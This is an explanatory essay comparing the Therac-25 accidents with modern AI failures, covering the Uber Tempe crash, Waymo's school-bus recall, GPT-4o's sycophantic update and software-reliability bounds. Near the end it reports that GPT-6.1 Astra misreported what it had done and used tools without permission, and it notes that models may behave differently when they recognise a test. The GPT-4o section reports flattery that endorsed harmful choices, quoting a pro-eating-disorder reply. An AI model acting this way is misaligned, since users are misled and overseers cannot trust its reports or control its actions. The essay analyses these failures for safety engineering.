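Conventional code does allow one kind of analysis that testing cannot match. A program moves between distinct states, so researchers can write down a simplified version and have a computer check every sequence of events in it. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, did this for the Therac-25, using Leveson and Turner's account. Their model has three parts, a terminal, a beam and a turntable, with 21 states between them. A separate model of the operator has five. The safety requirement, that the X-ray beam fire only with the turntable in the flattener position, is one line of logic:

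**G**(XFIRED → FLATMODE)

**G** means "at every moment", and the arrow means "only if".

The model meets this requirement as long as the operator follows the normal routine. The researchers represented each departure from the routine as an extra step in the operator's model, such as pressing the "up" key after choosing a mode. A set of extra steps is safe if no sequence of keys it permits can violate the requirement. Their program searched for the largest safe sets and found all four in about five seconds. Without a shortcut that skips redundant cases, the same search had not finished after five minutes.

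None of the four sets lets the operator choose "e", press "up" and change to "x". In the model, that sequence switches the beam to X-rays at once, but the turntable takes time to move the flattener into place. If the operator presses "enter" and then "b", the key that fires the beam, before the flattener arrives, XFIRED is true and FLATMODE is false. The researchers also modelled the Therac-20, whose hardware interlocks block the beam until the flattener is in place, and found that it tolerated this sequence.

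*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* works through a smaller version, in which the operator has four stages (choose, confirm, fire, finished) and four keys. A step consists of a starting stage, a key and a finishing stage, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible steps. Most make no physical sense, and each one included doubles the number of combinations to check, so the researchers asked OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 to pick out the plausible mistakes, and it proposed nine. A conventional program then checked all 2⁹ = 512 combinations and found that seven of the nine were safe, even when all seven were allowed together. One unsafe mistake was pressing "e" and remaining at the "choose" stage, since the operator could then press "x" and fire too soon.

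The check is exhaustive only for the mistakes on the list. The researchers reviewed the proposals by hand and judged six of GPT-5.2's nine physically possible. They accepted eight of the 21 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only five of the accepted steps appeared on both models' lists.

More seriously, neither model contains the fault that killed the patients at Tyler. The 2026 paper says that its unsafe step captures the "exact race condition" behind the accidents, and Meira-Góes and colleagues make a similar claim. But the operator at Tyler changed "x" to "e", and the models fail on the opposite edit, from "e" to "x". The models also fail because the turntable is late, whereas at Tyler the turntable followed the edit and the beam settings did not.

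Meira-Góes and colleagues propose making the terminal ignore all keys after "beam ready" until the turntable has finished turning. They used their program to show that this makes the modelled Therac-25 as robust as the Therac-20. This change would probably not have saved the men at Tyler, because the turntable was already in the position shown on the screen. To catch the real fault, a model would have to treat the beam settings and the turntable separately and include the eight-second gap. Neither model includes the counter involved in the Yakima accident, although it would be easy to add because it is a single byte with only 256 values.

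The method is powerful, and the safety requirement is the right one, but these two analyses are weak evidence that the method would have caught the errors in advance.

### Can a neural network repeat itself?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. Developers can turn sampling off by always taking the most probable token, which should make the answers identical, but in practice they often still differ.

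*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a race condition like the Therac-25's is usually not why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. The calculation that produces a token normally has no step whose result depends on which of the chip's parallel sums finishes first, although this is a popular explanation. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same results.

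The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its chips may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's answer can change with the number of other people using the service.

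To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with sampling switched off. It got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

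*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again without sampling, and found that models' accuracy varied between them. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 nearly removed the variation. In models that reason at length before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of argument. A method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) makes outputs at different levels of precision agree more often, with less than 4 per cent extra delay, but does not guarantee identical outputs. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, a provider may also replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, and then no setting will let a customer get the old answer back.

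All this looks like chance to a customer, much as Malfunction 54 did to the staff at Tyler, because the customer cannot see the condition that decides the outcome. The company that runs the model can replay a failure as often as it likes if it keeps the weights, the request, the random choices and the numerical settings. AECL could not replay four of its six accidents. Determinism is therefore a poor way to distinguish the Therac-25 from a neural network.

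### Where the difference lies

Being able to repeat a failure does not explain it, and the sceptics have a point here. Before anyone can look for a cause, they need to know that something went wrong. AECL's paperwork did not help with this, and an FDA reviewer complained that there was apparently no documented software specification. But even without one, 16,500 rads was clearly wrong when the prescription was for 180, and the rule that the machine had broken was easy to write down afterwards.

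The answers about Feynman are harder to judge. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true, and no rule determines which the model should have given. Developers can specify some requirements precisely, such as never outputting a particular password, but they have no comparable formula for giving sound advice or for declining a dangerous request without refusing a harmless one. Leveson writes that creating safety-critical software before identifying its safety requirements should count as malpractice. Developers of general-purpose chatbots can hardly avoid doing this, because they don't know in advance everything people will use the chatbots for.

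An exhaustive search would be impossible even with a precise rule. The model of the Therac-25 had 21 states, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different requests of 100 tokens.

Even when everyone agrees that a language model's answer was wrong, engineers may be unable to trace it to a faulty instruction. At Yakima the search for a cause ended at one instruction, which added one to Class3, and any programmer could see why that was a mistake. With the Feynman answers, engineers could find the exact token where the answers diverged and explain how rounding changed the choice, but they could not identify a step that made "Queens" and "New York" almost equally likely. They could list the billions of multiplications involved, and each would be correct. The preference comes from the weights taken together, and no programmer wrote it down. Interpretability research, which tries to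 explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity, can sometimes narrow the search, but it does not usually find an error as plain as the one involving Class3.

Repair is harder for the same reason. Developers often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts many weights that also help to produce answers on unrelated subjects, so correcting one behaviour may change another that nobody thought to test. The FDA had a similar worry about AECL's program, and asked for an analysis of how each change would affect the rest of the software. But a programmer could at least search that program for every instruction that used Class3, while no such search will reveal everything that depends on a given weight in a model.

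Developers can also leave the network unchanged and block its bad output, for example with a filter for certain phrases. The tape that AECL had hospitals put over the "cursor up" contacts worked similarly. It kept operators from triggering the editing error, which was still in the program, and did nothing about the counter error.

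## The Uber crash of 2018 and safeguards independent of the software

Leaving a fault in a program may be acceptable if something else reliably prevents the harm. Engineers call a protection an independent safeguard if it still works when the system it guards has failed. The Therac-20 had such safeguards, but the Therac-25 had too few. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, can be used to test whether the same lesson applies to a car that relied partly on machine learning.

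On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself on a test route in Tempe when it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, conducted a full inquiry, which the Therac-25 accidents never received. Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data, so *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's report, gives the software's output to a fraction of a second.

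### What the software made of her

The car had radar, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then used each object's label and earlier positions to predict where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Prediction and response |
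|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
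| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. So it tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian. That label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to measure her movement, because Uber had not designed the software to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.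 Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and several operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

Machine learning explains only part of the crash. The NTSB expects errors such as the unstable labels from a developing technology that relies on learning. But the rule that discarded the earlier positions was a design choice, and Uber's engineers could have found it without understanding the model's weights. No sensor failed, and much of the software's behaviour followed its design. In that respect the crash is more like the accidents that Leveson blames on flawed requirements than like the coding errors at Tyler.

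Uber had also deliberately delayed braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard again and the operator had a chance to act. It did not warn her that this second had begun. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

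Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. She was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which it could increase at 5 metres per second squared for each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39.

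### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a person drove the car and switched off when Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo said it was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

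Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's system would have started braking only about 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so most of the benefit came from braking immediately and hard.

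Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber ran its own simulation and found that its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. This result is weaker evidence about safety in general, because Uber's engineers had changed the software after studying this crash. Volvo had designed its system before the crash, without knowing what mistakes Uber's software would make.

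By December 2018 Uber had solved both technical problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. The problems were real, but they took at most nine months to fix. AECL had been similarly slow to fit an independent check on the turntable.

Until then, Uber's main protection in an emergency was the operator. From six seconds before impact until about one second before, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had reason to doubt this protection. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

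A human monitor is also less independent of the software than she appears, because the better the car drives, the less reason she has to keep watching. Her protection therefore tends to weaken as the software improves. The operator in the Uber crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### Stopping the beam after one pulse

AECL's final corrections gave the Therac-25 safeguards that worked even if its software was wrong. An accelerator delivers its beam in rapid pulses, and a new hardware circuit shut the beam off after one pulse if the radiation was too high. AECL also added a potentiometer, a sensor whose electrical output changes as a part turns, to measure the turntable's position independently. Another interlock kept the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.

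Safeguards independent of the software need checking too. In April 1987 the FDA found that AECL's description of the turntable circuit listed "high" signals where they should have been "low", and vice versa. The FDA also questioned the reliability of the potentiometer's design.

Ed Miller, who directed the FDA division that enforced device standards, explained the reasoning behind these additions in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote. Because the errors at Tyler and Yakima depended on such exact timing, he thought testing was unlikely to reveal every error of this type, and that the machine had to keep any such error from causing a catastrophe. The FDA could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, and Miller expected that more might appear, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic consequences.

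The refitted machines' clean record fits his prediction but doesn't establish how much the hardware contributed, because AECL fixed the known software errors at the same time. The circuit's design is better evidence, because the circuit responds to the radiation itself and would cut off an excessive pulse whether the cause was the editing error, the counter, a bad switch or something nobody had thought of. It would probably also have limited the three unexplained overdoses, if they came from a concentrated high-current beam.

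If engineers cannot trace a neural network's mistakes to particular instructions, they cannot count on finding and removing them one at a time. This makes safeguards that don't depend on understanding those mistakes more valuable. Volvo's system, for example, would have braked for the woman in Tempe regardless of how Uber's software labelled her.

### What an interlock needs

An interlock needs a quantity that a device can measure, a limit that engineers know to be safe, and enough time to act. The radiation in a pulse meets all these conditions, and the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach meet them fairly well. But braking is harder to automate than shutting off a beam, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash, while a patient can usually resume an interrupted treatment later. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18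 months before the Tempe crash, so Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking was independent of Uber's program, which is what mattered in Tempe, but it could still make mistakes. It too was partly software, and it had to recognise a person before it could respond, which is a much harder job than the hardware circuit in the Therac-25 had.

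The harmfulness of advice doesn't meet the conditions. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a medicine, the same sentence might help one patient and kill another. No instrument can detect the difference from the words, and the harm may follow weeks later. Code raises a similar difficulty. A program that deletes thousands of files could be a routine clean-up or an attack, depending on whose files they are and what their owner wanted.

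Developers can still set limits on measurable things around a model. They can cap its spending, block its network connections, or require a person's approval before it deletes anything. A block on network connections works without having to judge whether the code is malicious. Such limits are useful for systems that act through computers, but they do little for a person who receives bad advice and follows it.

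### When two protections fail together

When a second learned model has to do the checking, its value depends on how often the two models fail for the same reason.

Suppose that each of two protections fails once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to work. If the failures are independent, both protections fail together about once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures are common-cause failures. These happen once in 10,000 demands, and the rest rarely coincide:

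0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The two protections now fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third protection with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Halving the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause would nearly halve the risk.

Uber's car carried three kinds of sensor, and all of them worked. But their data went into one program that labeled objects and predicted their paths, so the extra sensors gave no protection against a mistake in that program.

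Learned models appear to make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote got some of these wrong because too many of the other models agreed on a wrong answer.

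Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

These results concern ordinary errors, so they do not show what fraction of a model's dangerous outputs its checker would also miss. If the model produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, the checker has the same failure rate overall, and half of the failures are shared, a dangerous answer gets through about once in 2,000 requests. The checker has then halved the risk, whereas multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would predict a thousandfold reduction.

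A developer could try to reduce the overlap by choosing a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But errors were also more alike among more accurate models, so a developer may have to accept a less accurate checker to get one whose errors differ more from those of the model it checks.

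### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless taxis now carry passengers. In December 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo explains the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

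Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. This caused no known problems around stopped school buses until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo therefore found the cause within about six weeks of the first known event, in a system far more complicated than the Therac-25.

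The violations continued. The Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA about 19 incidents. According to Government Technology, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. But Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) describes another violation after Waymo told the district on 17 November that the problem was fixed. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall.

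At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. Correcting the August error could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped without help and passed the bus only after the human check.

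In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. This is good evidence that violations continued, but it doesn't show that the update did nothing, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while NHTSA has had almost a year since then to collect reports. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since police do not cite every violation.

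Waymo has used a simpler protection against other hazards, which is to limit when and where its cars drive. NHTSA records that Waymo's software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, and that the company tightened the weather conditions in which they could operate while it worked on a permanent repair. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving when cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways. Such limits do not require the car to recognise a flood or a construction zone.

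The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, a limit that would have been even easier to define because it required only a clock. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused, saying its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. The restriction would have prevented Waymo's violations during those hours. However, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus on 12 January, so the benefit to children would have depended on who drove instead.

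## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 and confidence based on tests

Waymo refused the Austin district's request because it trusted its own measurements of how its cars behaved around school buses. AECL similarly trusted the Therac-25 because the machine had treated many patients without a known overdose. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a useful test of the lesson about overconfidence, because OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of its release despite good results from several kinds of test.

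The update made GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behavior called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject explains that a sycophantic model's answers may look better to the people who rate them without being any better.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

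OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison found this statement thin. He much preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025).

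OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people received answers like this or acted on them, so nobody can compare the harm with that of the Therac-25.

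### Rewarding agreement

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each update, it takes a model already trained to predict text, fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

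The April update added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery.

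Engineers had tested the update's changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also altered how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model with and without the new signal to see whether the flattery appeared only with it. In the terms used for the Therac-25, OpenAI had a likely cause and a way to remove the failure, but it had not shown that this cause produced the failure.

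### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage.

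The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later it wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

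None of the checks required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception, but mainly to track progress.

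There was good reason to take the testers' concerns seriously at the time, because the testers who raised them were judging the model's manner, and the favourable numbers contained little information about it. Hindsight makes it easy to side with them, but their unease is useful as a warning only if testers feel it more often before bad updates than before good ones. OpenAI has not published a count.

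Tim Still at Marietta asked AECL about one specific failure, which was a much clearer warning than the one OpenAI got from its own testers.

### What 2,700 hours can support

AECL's quality assurance manager testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. The same manager had claimed 2,700 hours of testing, but later clarified that this meant hours of use. Even if no overdoses had occurred in that time, it would have supported only a weak claim of safety.

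Suppose that each trial of a machine has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

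*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This formula gives the figure of one in 170 for the first 500 patients at Tyler. If each hour of use counts as one trial, 2,700 hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/2,700, or one failure in 900 hours. At that rate, all eleven machines, each treating patients for five hours a day, would together have caused an overdose about every 16 working days.

AECL's fault tree had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. If AECL meant this as an hourly rate, supporting it would take 750 million hours without a failure, or about 86,000 years on one machine. Supporting its figure of 10⁻¹¹ for selecting the wrong energy would take 34 million years.

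Even one in 900 is generous to AECL, because the formula applies only to a record without failures. The machines had already overdosed five people by the first meeting of Therac-25 users, which Leveson and Turner date to the summer of 1986.

AECL's hours fell short by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and no company could have closed that gap by testing longer. Two papers published in 1993, the same year as the standard account of the accidents, explain why. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first ask why probability should apply to software at all, since a program does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect. They answer that the faults are fixed but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside.

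The two NASA engineers then considered a system that must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Testers also repair the bugs they find, so a program's past improvement could be used to predict its future reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

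Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered evidence other than testing, including backup systems and good engineering practice. They concluded that all of it combined would often fall short of the most demanding requirements by several orders of magnitude. In those cases, society could decline to use the system, or accept a less strict requirement and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

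They did not set a universal limit on what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call the idea of such a limit absurd, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. More of the doubt is now about whether the test itself can be trusted, including its "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right.

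OpenAI's problem was largely its test oracle. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, but not whether its answers were good for them. The Therac-25's misleading dose display was also a bad oracle, since a tester who relied on it would have missed the overdoses at Tyler.

The number of trials still matters for rare failures in a widely used chatbot. Suppose OpenAI had an oracle that recognised every harmful answer, and it found none in a million conversations. The upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations would be three in a million. If 500 million people then had one conversation each per week, up to 1,500 conversations a week could include a harmful answer without contradicting the test result.

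### When use changes after the test

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Butler and Finelli make the same assumption when they define life testing as running a system under its actual operating conditions. At Tyler, the conditions changed as the operator gained experience.

The first operators of the Therac-25 complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key instead of retyping them. A practised operator could then correct one entry and press return through the rest of the screen in a few seconds. The change was sensible, but it let operators finish an edit much more easily within the eight seconds in which the software could miss it.

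Testers who type slowly learn nothing about this danger, however long they test. Suppose that one treatment in 1,000 includes a very fast edit, and that half of those edits cause an overdose. The clinic's failure rate is then one in 2,000 treatments. Testers who never make a fast edit could record a million treatments without an overdose and calculate an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. Their calculation would be correct, but the bound would apply only to treatments without fast edits.

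OpenAI's A/B test was more realistic, because real users brought their own questions. But OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more requests for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Someone who gets encouragement for a bad decision may press thumbs-up straight away and regret the decision a month later, too late for a short trial to record the regret.

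### No faulty line to correct

At Yakima, one instruction in the software was plainly a mistake, but OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update mention no coding error. The training software apparently did what its engineers intended, and the new signal was useful for most purposes, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The GPT-4o fault was also one of degree. A chatbot should be supportive, but the update made GPT-4o too supportive. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test, but someone still has to decide how much agreement is too much.

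OpenAI had a much easier remedy than AECL. It restored the earlier model in about a day, without first having to understand the fault. AECL had no obviously safe version to restore, because the Therac-20's software already contained the editing error. The restored GPT-4o was better balanced, though it may still have been somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

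A company that can quickly restore the old model needs to establish less before it releases an update. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss, which is reasonable for a change in tone. The argument is much weaker where a single bad answer can do permanent harm, since restoring the old model does not help a person who has already acted on the advice. It is also not a reason to give everyone the update within two days. OpenAI would have learned the same thing from a slower release that exposed fewer people.

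OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

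### The model OpenAI held back

AI developers can reply that they are no longer overconfident in the way AECL was. AECL told its customers that an overdose was impossible, while OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its evaluations would not catch everything. Developers also publish test results. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a safety overview that described an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people want, which could block even internal use. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements.

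The best evidence for the reply came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The company's explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

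This was a change from the spring of 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Now a bad result on deception had helped to stop a launch, as the company had promised it would. OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. The loss was smaller than it might have been because, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and so already had a new model to sell.

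One cancelled release is weak evidence about the models that a company does release. Zeff calls the cancellation rare among major developers, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. Published results also need careful reading. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

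That is encouraging, and a test based on the company's own work is probably closer to real use than a set of exam questions. But "half as many" is a comparison, like AECL's "five orders of magnitude", so it doesn't show how often the new model misbehaves. For a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be one in 18,000. That bound would hold only if the monitoring caught every case and the model behaved the same way in the simulation as outside it. The second condition is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

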